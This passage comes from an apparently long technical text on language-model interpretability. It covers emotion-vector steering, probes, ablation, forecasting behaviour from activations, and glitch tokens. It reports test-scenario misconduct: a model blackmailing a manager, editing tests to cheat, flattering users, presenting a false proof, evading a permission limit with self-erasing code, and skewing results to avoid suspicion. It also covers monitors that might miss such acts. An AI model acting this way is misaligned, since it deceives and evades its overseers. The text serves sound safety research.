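Anger had a less regular effect. Adding "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model wrote a furious message exposing the affair to the whole company, which gave away its leverage and so did not count as blackmail. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same outcome. A study that reported only the blackmail rate at high strengths could have wrongly concluded that anger makes the model safer.

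Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail. In those transcripts, the model wrote confidently and expressed few of the moral doubts that usually appeared even when it blackmailed the manager. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the rate, so unpleasant emotions did not always increase blackmail. The differences between emotions are also a partial control. If any change of this size disrupted the model's judgment in the same way, all the vectors should have moved the rate in the same direction.

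To test reward hacking, the researchers gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could say so, or it could cheat, for example by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into the code. As the steering strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Both figures come from steered runs, so they don't show the increase over the model's normal rate. "Calm" had the opposite effect, as the model cheated about 65% of the time when the researchers subtracted it and about 10% when they added it.

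As the list-summing example showed, steering a model toward "desperate" can make it cheat without any visible emotion in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues report that visible emotion generally increased with steering strength, so weak steering can change the model's behavior before it noticeably changes its tone.

Adding "calm" also made the model more likely to give in to users in a test of sycophancy, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Subtracting them made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" added at 0.1, it encouraged the belief and called the ability a gift. With "calm" subtracted at the same strength, it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

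### From a possible cause to the usual one

These experiments show that a direction can change behavior at a given strength, but not that it usually does so in ordinary runs. Suppose a model cheats whenever 2p + 3d is greater than 4, where p and d are readings for time pressure and desperation. In ordinary runs, p varies between 0 and 3 and d between 0 and 0.1. Raising d by 1.5 adds 4.5 to the sum, so the steered model cheats every time. Without steering, d adds at most 0.3, so time pressure decides almost every case.

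Whether this problem applies depends on how large the steering is relative to ordinary readings. In the comparison of Claude before and after post-training, the average cosines listed for seven emotion vectors ranged from −0.036 to 0.041. A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to a projection of 4% of the activation's length, so steering at 0.05 adds more than any of those averages. Readings at particular tokens in a blackmail transcript may be much higher, so a more useful comparison would be with readings from the same scenario and layers.

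Subtracting a vector comes closer to testing what normally causes the behavior, but it doesn't necessarily set the reading to zero, as ablation would. If the "desperate" reading is 3% of the activation's length, subtracting 5% leaves −2%. That is lower than a neutral text might produce, and the fall in blackmail could come from this negative reading.

A second uncertainty is whether the effect is specific to emotion or comes from an associated situation, such as having few options left. Comparing several emotion vectors does not settle this, because each emotion has its own typical situations. Random directions of the same size control for general disruption, but they do not settle it either, because a direction for "few options" would also have a larger effect than random directions.

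### Accurate probes as steering directions

A probe's direction can be excellent for reading but poor for steering. Suppose that an activation has two entries that rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to emotion. Neutral texts give (n, n) and sad texts give (n + 1, n), where n varies widely from text to text. The probe w = (1, −1) separates them perfectly, because w · a is 0 for neutral texts and 1 for sad ones. But adding w to a neutral activation gives (n + 1, n − 1), which no sad text produces. Adding the difference between the two averages, (1, 0), gives (n + 1, n), which is a normal sad activation. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the probes that were best for reading user attributes were not the best for steering.

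Choi and Weber tested the direction of an accurate probe in Llama 3 70B, a logistic regression that separated joy from anger. They steered the model both ways along this direction while it answered the prompt "Write one sentence." The prompt has almost no content, so emotion in the sentence should come from the steering. Three people who did not know the conditions rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 for positivity and coherence.

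Some of the sentences came from a second method that steered toward neutral as well as the target. Choi and Weber had found that emotions lie roughly along a V shape, with neutral at the point. They reasoned that a straight line from joy to anger would cross a region the model's activations rarely enter, and going through neutral might avoid it.

| Steering | Positivity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
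| Toward joy | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Toward joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 |
| Toward anger | 1.07 | 2.47 |
| Toward anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 |

All three raters agreed that the emotional tone moved as intended, but the sentences steered toward anger were mostly garbled. With direct steering, only 46% of their words were recognizable English, and about 40% of those were swear words. Steering through neutral raised the share of recognizable words to 53% but did not make the sentences more coherent.

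The anger result is weak evidence that the model uses this direction to write angry text, because angry text is usually still written in sentences. Choi and Weber suggest that the steering pushed activations into a region that later layers could not process, or that training had weakened the model's representations of negative emotions. The joy result is more convincing, but the experiment did not compare it with unsteered text or with steering along random directions. Without steering, Llama's sentences might also score above the neutral value of 5.

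### Neurons and attention heads

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.2 3B that produce emotional text. They wrote 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed the model to reply to each one in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For every outcome, they subtracted the average activation over the six emotions from the activation for each emotion, which cancels the content of the scenario. The resulting emotion directions may partly represent the instruction, because the model was told which emotion to express.

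Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. A neuron adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. Its contribution to an emotion reading is its activity times the dot product of its output vector with the emotion direction. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons by this contribution, and ranked the heads by how much the reading fell when they set each one to zero.

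The researchers then set the highest-ranked neurons or heads in every layer to zero and ran the model on new scenarios. The reading dropped sharply after the first two to four neurons per layer and then leveled off, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. This does not show that the neurons are necessary for emotional text, because the researchers measured the change in the reading, not in what the model wrote, and they had picked the neurons that contributed most to the reading. Removing a neuron that adds 0.6 to the reading lowers it by 0.6 whether or not later layers use that neuron.

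Wang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, this time measuring the text. For each emotion, they assembled a "circuit" of about 560 neurons and attention heads across all layers. They removed the instruction to express the emotion and instead added the emotion's typical activity to these components. GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of the replies matched the target emotion, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering and 98.96% for instructing the model. The circuits for different emotions shared only 6% of their neurons but 45% of their heads.

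This is strong evidence that activating a small set of components is enough to produce emotional text in Llama. This method was much less reliable in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Even with the added activity doubled, only 66% of replies matched the target emotion, and for anger 18% did. Ordinary steering worked in more than 90% of cases for happiness and surprise, but in less than 5% for the four negative emotions. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made negative emotions harder to produce in Qwen.

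The Qwen controls also weaken the claim that a few components dominate. Removing two neurons per layer lowered the anger reading by 100, but removing 512 lowered it by 837, so the effect did not level off as it had in Llama. For five of the six emotions, removing one random attention head per layer lowered the reading more than removing the top-ranked head. But when eight heads were removed per layer, the top-ranked ones had larger effects than random ones.

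### Erasing information from activations

To ablate several directions at once, researchers first find a set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans them, and place these in the columns of a matrix Q. The product Q Qᵀ h is then the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, and ablation subtracts it:

h′ = h − β Q Qᵀ h

Setting β = 1 removes the whole part, and β = 0.4 removes 40% of it. If the subspace consists of the first two entries, full removal turns (3, 4, 12) into (0, 0, 12).

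Choosing the subspace is difficult because removing one direction often leaves some information about the concept behind, as Gonen and Goldberg showed for gender in word vectors. Khan and colleagues mention two methods for removing the rest. Iterative nullspace projection, introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020, trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear classifier does better than guessing. LEACE, published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, reaches the same goal with a single calculation designed to change the activations as little as possible.

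Elazar and colleagues (2021) used such erasure in amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's activations and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, the model probably did not rely on the part that was removed, though it might still use a nonlinear trace of the property, which these methods can leave behind. If the predictions do get worse, the property may not be the reason, since erasing it also removes anything that varies along the same directions. For instance, erasing sentiment from a model's activations on movie reviews could also remove some information about genre.

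### Khan and colleagues' test on sentiment

Khan and colleagues asked whether Qwen2.5 uses emotion directions when it labels a text positive or negative. They computed eight directions from GoEmotions, one each for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Each direction was the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span only seven dimensions.

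They also combined the eight into a valence direction, which runs from the four unpleasant emotions to the four pleasant ones, and steered with it. They measured the effect on the output margin, which is the log probability of "positive" minus the log probability of "negative". The table gives the average change in this margin on tweets at a steering strength of 5%.

| Direction | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
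|---|---|---|
| Valence, uncleaned | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Valence, after removing the main direction in neutral text | 0.39 | 1.21 |
| Difference between positive and negative labeled tweets | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| Random, median of 50 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Random, largest of 50 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

A change of 1.21 multiplies the odds of "positive" by 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%. The uncleaned direction had less effect than the most effective random one. One component accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text, and the uncleaned direction probably lay mostly along it. Removing this component raised the direction's cosine with the labeled sentiment direction from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the larger one.

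In an ablation test, fully removing the uncleaned emotion subspace lowered accuracy on 600 tweets from about 87% to 78% in both models, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one percentage point. This comparison is unfair because random dimensions mostly miss the directions along which activations vary most. Khan and colleagues measured the energy of each change, which is the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the activation. Removing the emotion subspace produced a change of 4.66% in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one, compared with only 0.77% and 0.35% for random removal.

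They therefore reduced β for each text until removing the emotion part changed the activations by as much energy as removing the random part. They repeated this with 50 random subspaces on the TweetEval tweets and on 600 movie-review sentences from SST-2. The table shows the results for the uncleaned directions. The extra loss is the drop in accuracy beyond that caused by random removal, in percentage points.

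| | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | Reviews, 0.5B | Reviews, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, nothing removed | 87.17 | 87.50 | 90.00 | 81.67 |
| After random removal | 86.39 | 87.04 | 89.81 | 81.70 |
| After matched emotion removal | 84.00 | 85.94 | 89.15 | 81.14 |
| Extra loss | 2.39 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 95% interval for the extra loss | 1.21 to 3.67 | 0.22 to 2.05 | −0.10 to 1.49 | 0.12 to 1.09 |
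| Adjusted p-value | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.298 | 0.110 |

Out of 600 tweets, an extra loss of 2.39 points is about 14 more errors, and 1.10 points is about 7. The study made eight comparisons, counting those with cleaned directions, so a low p-value could easily arise by chance. The Holm method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. After the correction, all four effects on tweets were significant and none of those on reviews were. The evidence for the larger model is borderline even on tweets, because stricter intervals covering all eight comparisons included zero. Khan and colleagues had also looked at these tweets earlier in the project, and they call both analyses exploratory.

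Matching the energy makes the comparison fairer, but the test then removes only some of the emotion part. Energy grows with the square of β, so the average figures imply a β of about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. Most of the emotion part therefore remained, and a later layer could read it at reduced strength. The matched test shows that the model is more sensitive to small changes in the emotion subspace than to random changes of the same size. The nine-point drop is better evidence of what happens without the subspace, but it has no control of equal size. Seven directions taken from other properties of the texts, such as topic, could provide one if activations varied as much along them as along the emotion directions.

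The results also don't show that emotion itself matters. The uncleaned emotion subspace contained 57 to 59% of the squared length of the labeled sentiment direction for tweets, compared with about 1% or less for random subspaces. Removing this subspace therefore also removes much of what separates positive from negative text. The model might use only this general sentiment, and not whether a negative tweet is sad or angry. One could test this by removing the sentiment direction first, then checking whether removing the rest of the emotion subspace causes any further loss.

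In the classifiers described earlier, adding the eight emotion readings to the output margin raised accuracy on tweets from 85.9% to 92.1% for the smaller model and from 92.5% to 94.0% for the larger one. Either the activations contained information that the model did not fully use in its answers, or the readings helped the classifier learn how TweetEval's labelers judge tweets.

The results on Amazon reviews favor the second explanation. The readings' advantage shrank to 0.5 points for the smaller model and became a loss of 0.3 points for the larger one. Classifiers trained on movie reviews gained 1.6 points for the smaller model and essentially nothing for the larger one.

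## Predicting what the model will say from a reading

To test a reading as a forecast, researchers check whether an early reading predicts what the model writes later, without changing its activations as they would in steering. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a developer could track vectors such as "desperate" during training or deployment, and examine the output more closely when a reading jumps. They think this might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviors, because desperation can arise in many situations.

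### The token before the answer

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the first 20 tokens of each reply in the eight conversations where the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's. They took emotion readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", and averaged the readings over the tokens of the reply. The reply readings had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message, so readings at the colon account for 76% of the variation in the reply readings and those at the end of the user's message for 35%.

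Eight prompts are a very small sample. If each prompt counted as one observation, the 95% intervals for the correlations would run from 0.43 to 0.98 for the colon and from −0.20 to 0.91 for the user's message, so they overlap widely. The correlations seem to pool readings for several emotions, which adds data points but no new conversations, and can also inflate a correlation. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases. If it stayed high in every reply while "angry" stayed low, the readings at the colon would correlate with those in the replies even if they could not distinguish one reply from another.

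The three published correlations are also hard to reconcile. Readings at the end of the user's message and at the colon correlated at only 0.11. If all three correlations came from the same data, these two earlier readings would together account for at least 98% of the variation in the reply readings. That is implausibly high, so the correlations probably came from different sets of readings.

A more serious limitation is that the outcome was itself a probe reading. If the "calm" vector also responds to businesslike prose, it would read high both before and during a businesslike reply, which would raise the correlation even if no reader found the reply calm. The test shows that a reading at the colon tends to persist into the first sentence or two. Ratings from people who saw only the replies could show whether it also predicts the tone readers would hear.

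### Predicting choices between tasks

In the experiment on Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues took readings on the words for each of the 64 activities in one set of prompts and computed the preference scores separately, from the model's choices in another set. Without steering, the "blissful" reading correlated with the scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74, so each alone accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. But some of the activities were clearly harmful, and anyone who read the list could have predicted much of the ranking. A harder test would use only activities of one kind, such as routine office work.

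In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar analysis in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The analysis compared emotion readings with the model's choices between tasks under four wordings of the question. The table gives the strongest positive and negative correlations.

| Wording of the question | Strongest positive | Strongest negative |
|---|---|---|
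| Formal | awestruck, 0.50 | indifferent, −0.61 |
| Casual | awestruck, 0.42 | indifferent, −0.54 |
| Which task it would most enjoy | awestruck, 0.42 | indifferent, −0.58 |
| Which task would be most helpful | desperate, 0.48 | bored, −0.56 |

A high "desperate" reading was associated with tasks the model treated as helpful, probably because people in desperate situations need help most. The same reading could therefore predict a choice to help in one test and blackmail in another.

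Across several Claude models, the link with arousal was also more consistent than the link with valence (pleasantness). *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* cites correlations from the system card of 0.35 to 0.43 for arousal and −0.14 to 0.22 for valence. The system card concluded that the readings track engagement. In Sonnet 4.5, however, pleasant emotions had predicted preference, so a forecasting rule from one model and set of tasks may not hold for another.

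### One reading for fifty runs

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared readings with how often the model blackmailed in runs without steering. They wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times on the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, both on the prompt and at the colon. They call the correlation imperfect, and with only six versions, one unusual version could change it considerably.

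These readings can't show which of the 50 runs will end in blackmail. The activation at the colon depends only on the text up to that point, and random sampling begins only with the first token of the reply, so all 50 runs of a prompt have the same reading. If 11 of them end in blackmail, an alarm based on this reading either goes off for all 50, with 39 false alarms, or misses all 11.

The reading can still indicate how often a prompt leads to blackmail. A hypothetical example with two prompts shows how the two kinds of prediction can be confused.

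| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the reply | low | high | |
| Runs that end in blackmail | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 35 of 100 |
| AUROC of the reading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Within either prompt, the reading is no better than chance at picking out bad runs. The AUROC of 0.77 over both prompts (counting ties as half) comes entirely from distinguishing the prompts.

Even a perfect forecast of the blackmail rate leaves a lot of uncertainty about single runs. The forecast error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for blackmail and 0 otherwise. Forecasting 35% for every run gives an error of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Forecasting each prompt's exact rate, 10% for prompt A and 60% for prompt B, gives (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.165, which is only about 27% lower.

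A developer could also estimate the rate by running the prompt many times. If the true rate is 22%, 50 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A reading has the advantage of requiring only one pass over the prompt, before the model responds.

Once the reply begins, the runs diverge and so do their readings. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged the readings over everything the model wrote in each run. But this average includes any blackmail email, so it partly reflects blackmail that has already happened. A forecast within a run would need a cutoff, such as the 100th token of the reply, and a comparison with what can be inferred from the text up to that point. In one transcript, for example, before drafting the message, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would email the manager about his affair.

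### Predicting a trait from a persona vector

Developers might also want to forecast a lasting trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically collects activations for two contrasting groups. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and the book lists monitoring among its uses.

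How well such a vector predicts a trait depends heavily on the prompts in the test. Developers often begin a conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions for the model. Suppose three system prompts discourage flattery and three encourage it, and raters score the flattery in the replies from 0 to 100.

| Instructions | Readings before the reply | Flattery in the replies | Correlation |
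|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage flattery | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 10, 20 | 0 |
| Encourage flattery | 7, 8, 9 | 80, 70, 80 | 0 |
| All six prompts | | | 0.95 |

The overall correlation of 0.95 shows only that the reading distinguishes the two kinds of instruction, which anyone can do from the text of the prompts. In deployment, the system prompt may be the same in every conversation, and the developer needs to know which conversations will lead to flattery. Only the correlation within one kind of prompt measures how well the reading predicts this, and in this example it is zero.

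### Internal contents that the model can report

A reading can be accurate and still fail to predict what the model will say, because a model can represent a concept without writing about it. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", a readout of its activations ranked "orange" first at several layers, but the model kept copying the sentence.

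The readout used the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. For an activation h(ℓ) at layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change to each entry would change the final activation at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J(ℓ). Apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes U J(ℓ) h(ℓ), whereas the logit lens computes U h(ℓ). A token ranks high if, on average across many contexts, the activation would make the model more likely to say that token now or later.

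The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction. The paper calls what a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can represent together the "J-space". To measure how much of a concept lies there, the researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, took the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's variance was in the J-space, so that component was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

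This small component had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, while they swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder. A probe could therefore get a strong signal from a part of the activation that has little effect on what the model names. Splitting an emotion vector in the same way would show whether its J-space component predicts the tone of a reply better than the rest.

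Information outside the J-space can also affect what the model writes. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage, it called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in both kinds of task, so its presence didn't show whether the model's output depended on it. Anthropic states in a summary of the research that most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

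The paper also applied the lens to the blackmail scenario, where the readout just before the model's reply contained "leverage" and "threatening". Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 ordinary runs (30 on each of six prompts), so any alarm triggered by these words would have been false.

The readout also showed one reason for the restraint, since it contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of the runs. After the researchers ablated the directions for such words, it did so in only 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The early words about coercion therefore indicated an option the model recognized, but whether it acted on that option depended partly on whether it represented the scenario as fake.

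The lens could also miss misconduct. It covers only concepts that a single token can name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readouts. They warn that a model might carry out a well-practiced misbehavior without using the J-space.

### Emotion readings in safety tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how emotion readings changed as the model failed at difficult tasks. In one case, the model was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled for a trivial case with some variables set to zero. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect final proof. These readings followed the model's apparent progress and did not indicate that the proof was wrong.

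In another case, a command-line tool returned no output across 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while the "desperate" reading rose gradually as the model tried stranger workarounds. The readings added little to what the text already showed, because the model wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code.

The researchers also averaged readings over 40 examples of "answer thrashing", in which the model repeatedly writes a word other than the one it intends. The readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked at the first mistake and returned to normal when the model recovered. A monitor could use this pattern to detect thrashing but not to predict it, because the spike came with the mistake.

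Anthropic reports that readings for "desperate" and similar emotions sometimes rose before reward hacking. It concludes that representations of negative emotion may contribute to some undesirable behaviors, which is a reason to address them apart from any concern for the model's welfare. It also reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped developers find and fix poorly framed training tasks.

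To judge the reading as a forecast, one would have to count how often it rose before hacking, how often it rose and no hacking followed, and how often hacking occurred without a rise. The phrase "in some cases" doesn't give those counts. Sofroniew and colleagues give examples of high readings in harmless situations. The "desperate" reading rose when Claude noticed how many tokens it had used in a long coding session. The "angry" reading rose while Claude considered, and then refused, a request to exploit young gamblers, so an alarm for anger would have flagged a refusal that the developer wants.

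The sign of the relationship can also change with the type of misbehavior. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* points to another part of the system card, which examined destructive actions that a model might take while using software tools for a task. In ordinary runs, these actions went with higher readings for pleasant emotions and lower readings for unpleasant emotions. A monitor that checked only for desperation could therefore miss a model that deletes something it shouldn't while its "desperate" reading is low.

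The same paper's main concern is concealment. In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In another, it deliberately widened a confidence interval so that its result would look less suspicious. Anthropic found that sparse autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes, but reported no emotion readings. The paper proposes taking those readings. If they were flat while the concealment features were active, an emotion monitor would have missed both episodes. Two episodes could show that such a gap exists but are too few to show how common it is.

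### A protocol for testing forecasts

None of these studies tested a fixed alarm on new prompts against an independent judgment of the text. A test could proceed as follows:

1. Use one set of prompts to choose the vector, layer, token position and threshold, then leave them unchanged.
2. Test on new prompts from different situations. Include harmless ones that should also raise the reading, such as a frightened user asking for help.
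3. Run each prompt many times to estimate how often the behavior occurs.
4. Have people, or a separate model, score the replies without seeing the readings. The scoring should cover related misconduct too, such as exposing the affair to the whole company, which did not count as blackmail.
5. Train a competing predictor that sees only the text of the prompt, using the same training examples.
6. Report how well each predictor ranks prompts within one kind of situation as well as across all of them, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of prompts. Three hundred runs of six prompts are still only six tests of a reading taken before the reply.

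The model computes the activation from the prompt, so the practical question in step 5 is whether the reading predicts the model's output better than a text classifier or another language model given the same prompt.

Garg's share of headroom measures how much of the avoidable error the reading removes. In the example with blackmail rates of 10% and 60%, any forecast made before the reply has an expected error of at least 0.165. Suppose the prompt-only predictor has an error of 0.190, and adding the reading lowers it to 0.180. The reading has then removed 0.010 of the avoidable 0.025, or 40%. If the error stays at 0.190, the reading may still describe the model's activations correctly, but a monitor could predict the reply just as well from the prompt alone.

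## Finding anomalous tokens in the embedding table

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that make a model behave erratically. Most stand for strings that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Researchers can search the embedding table for unusual entries and then test them.

### Odd strings near the center

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* using k-means to cluster the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2. When they listed the tokens nearest to each cluster's centroid (the average of its vectors), the same strange strings kept appearing. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space.

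A token in the middle of the table tends to appear in such lists because averaging moves a cluster's centroid toward the middle. Suppose a cluster contains (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Its centroid is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is 0.87 away from each member but only 0.5 away from a token at (0, 0, 0, 0). The central token is nearest to the centroid even if its meaning is unrelated to the cluster.

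Rumbelow and Watkins then measured distances from the centroid of the whole table. They also tested each model on copying 85 of the odd tokens, after showing it three examples of a string followed by its copy.

| Model | Average distance from centroid | Distance of one odd token | Odd tokens copied | Random English words copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 (" externalToEVA") | 21% | 82% |
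| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 (" SolidGoldMagikarp") | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 3.33 (" RandomRedditor") | 51% | 98% |

The pattern was reversed in GPT-2 XL, where the odd tokens were among the farthest from the centroid and the nearest included common words such as " It" and " That". GPT-2 XL also copied the odd tokens more often. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being close to the centroid might make a token harder to repeat, but three models that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for this.

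The embeddings of GPT-3 were not public, so they tested it only with prompts. When asked to repeat " Dragonbound", a GPT-3 model answered "Deity". They estimated that about 15% of its answers to such requests contained the unrelated fragment " newcom". Their search produced 374 candidate tokens, and they judged 133 of these "truly weird". ChatGPT or GPT-3 could repeat the other 241 at least some of the time.

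### How unused tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers build the vocabulary of most current models with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes or characters and counts how often each neighboring pair occurs in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats until the vocabulary is full. Developers usually do this before they train the model, and often use different text for the two steps.

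A string that is common in the text sample used to build the tokenizer can become a token even if it rarely appears in the model's training data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" appears to be the username of someone in a Reddit community whose members count upward, one number per comment. Such posts could have made the name frequent in the tokenizer's sample, and a later filter could have removed those posts from the model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but the exact data are not public.

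StarCoder2, a model for programming, has public training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of its unused tokens to a single document that showed how long a Java variable name can be. Merging also leaves intermediate tokens that have little use of their own. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitromeFan" and " TheNitrome", which was a step toward the longer token.

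Reusing another developer's tokenizer makes the mismatch worse. Using a method described below, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 severely under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data. They confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, which has a vocabulary of about the same size but a tokenizer built from the model's own training data.

### What training does to an unused token

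The trace an unused token leaves depends on whether the model's embeddings are tied. Models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while models with untied embeddings use a separate matrix for each.

In an untied model, prediction errors change a token's input vector only when the token occurs in the training text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, so an unused token's input vector ends up very short. For example, a vector that loses 0.01% of its length at each of 50,000 steps keeps less than 1% of its original length. Without weight decay, an unused token's vector stays at its small starting value.

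Output vectors change at every step, because the model gives every token some probability. With plain gradient descent, the change in the output vector u of a token is

change in u = −η × (p − y) × h

Here h is the final activation, p is the probability the model gave the token, η is the learning rate, and y is 1 if the token was the correct one and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, y is always 0, so each step moves its vector a little in the direction opposite to h. All unused tokens get similar updates, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions.

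In a tied model, the same pushes act on the only vector a token has. A short vector is therefore a useful sign of an unused token in an untied model, but a shared direction is the better sign in a tied one. Land and Bartolo also found exceptions caused by training details. GPT-NeoX and the related Pythia models apply weight decay only to weights used in the current step, so the vectors of their unused tokens are short but not close to zero.

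### When a token can never have the highest logit

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents. For three points in a plane it is a triangle. If a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors, no activation can make its logit the highest.

A vector u(0) inside the hull is a weighted average of other output vectors:

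u(0) = a(1) u(1) + … + a(n) u(n)

The weights a(1) to a(n) are positive or zero and add up to 1. Taking the dot product of both sides with h gives

h · u(0) = a(1) [h · u(1)] + … + a(n) [h · u(n)]

The token's logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It can equal the largest only if every token with a positive weight has that same logit.

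Suppose tokens A, B and C have the output vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−4, −4), and a glitch token G has (1, 0). G is inside the triangle they form, because (1, 0) is half of A plus a quarter each of B and C.

| Final activation h | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 12 | 4 | −16 | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | −4 | 8 | −4 | −1 |

The first activation points exactly along G's vector, yet A still wins.

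The proof assumes that logits are plain dot products. Some models also add a constant, or bias, to each token's logit, and a large enough bias could give G the highest logit. For these models, the proof holds only if G's vector is still inside the hull after we append each token's bias to its vector.

It also assumes that the model always picks the token with the highest logit. With ordinary random sampling, the model would produce G about 4.7% of the time from the first activation in the table. A model that can't produce a token may still produce its string, for example by writing " Skydragon" as " Sky" followed by "dragon".

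A point near the centroid can still be outside the hull. The points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) form a flat triangle. The point (0, −0.01) is just outside the triangle but only 0.04 from its centroid, and with h = (0, −1) this point has the highest score.

A rough way to test how many tokens meet the condition is to replace h with random directions and record which token's embedding has the highest dot product with each. Across 3 million random directions, 510 of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens never came first. These included 85 of the 133 "truly weird" tokens (64%), compared with 1% of the whole vocabulary. In a same-sized table of random vectors, every token came first at least 16 times.

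The other 48 weird tokens ranked first at least once, so they can't be inside the hull of that table. The 85 that never ranked first may be inside, but their absence from first place doesn't prove it. A token that ranks first once in 10 million draws on average has a 74% chance of never ranking first in 3 million.

These results have two further limitations. The draws appear to have used GPT-J's input vectors, but the proof is about output vectors. GPT-J has separate input and output vectors and adds a bias to its output scores, so a test on the output vectors could give different results. The tokens that never came first also included 72 of the first 93 in the vocabulary, which are mostly single letters, digits and punctuation marks. Language models routinely produce many of these, so a token that never comes first for random directions can still come first for the activations a model computes.

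The convex hull argument may explain why some glitch tokens never appear in a model's output. It doesn't explain why they disrupt the model when they appear in its input, because that effect depends on the input vector.

### Ranking tokens by their weights

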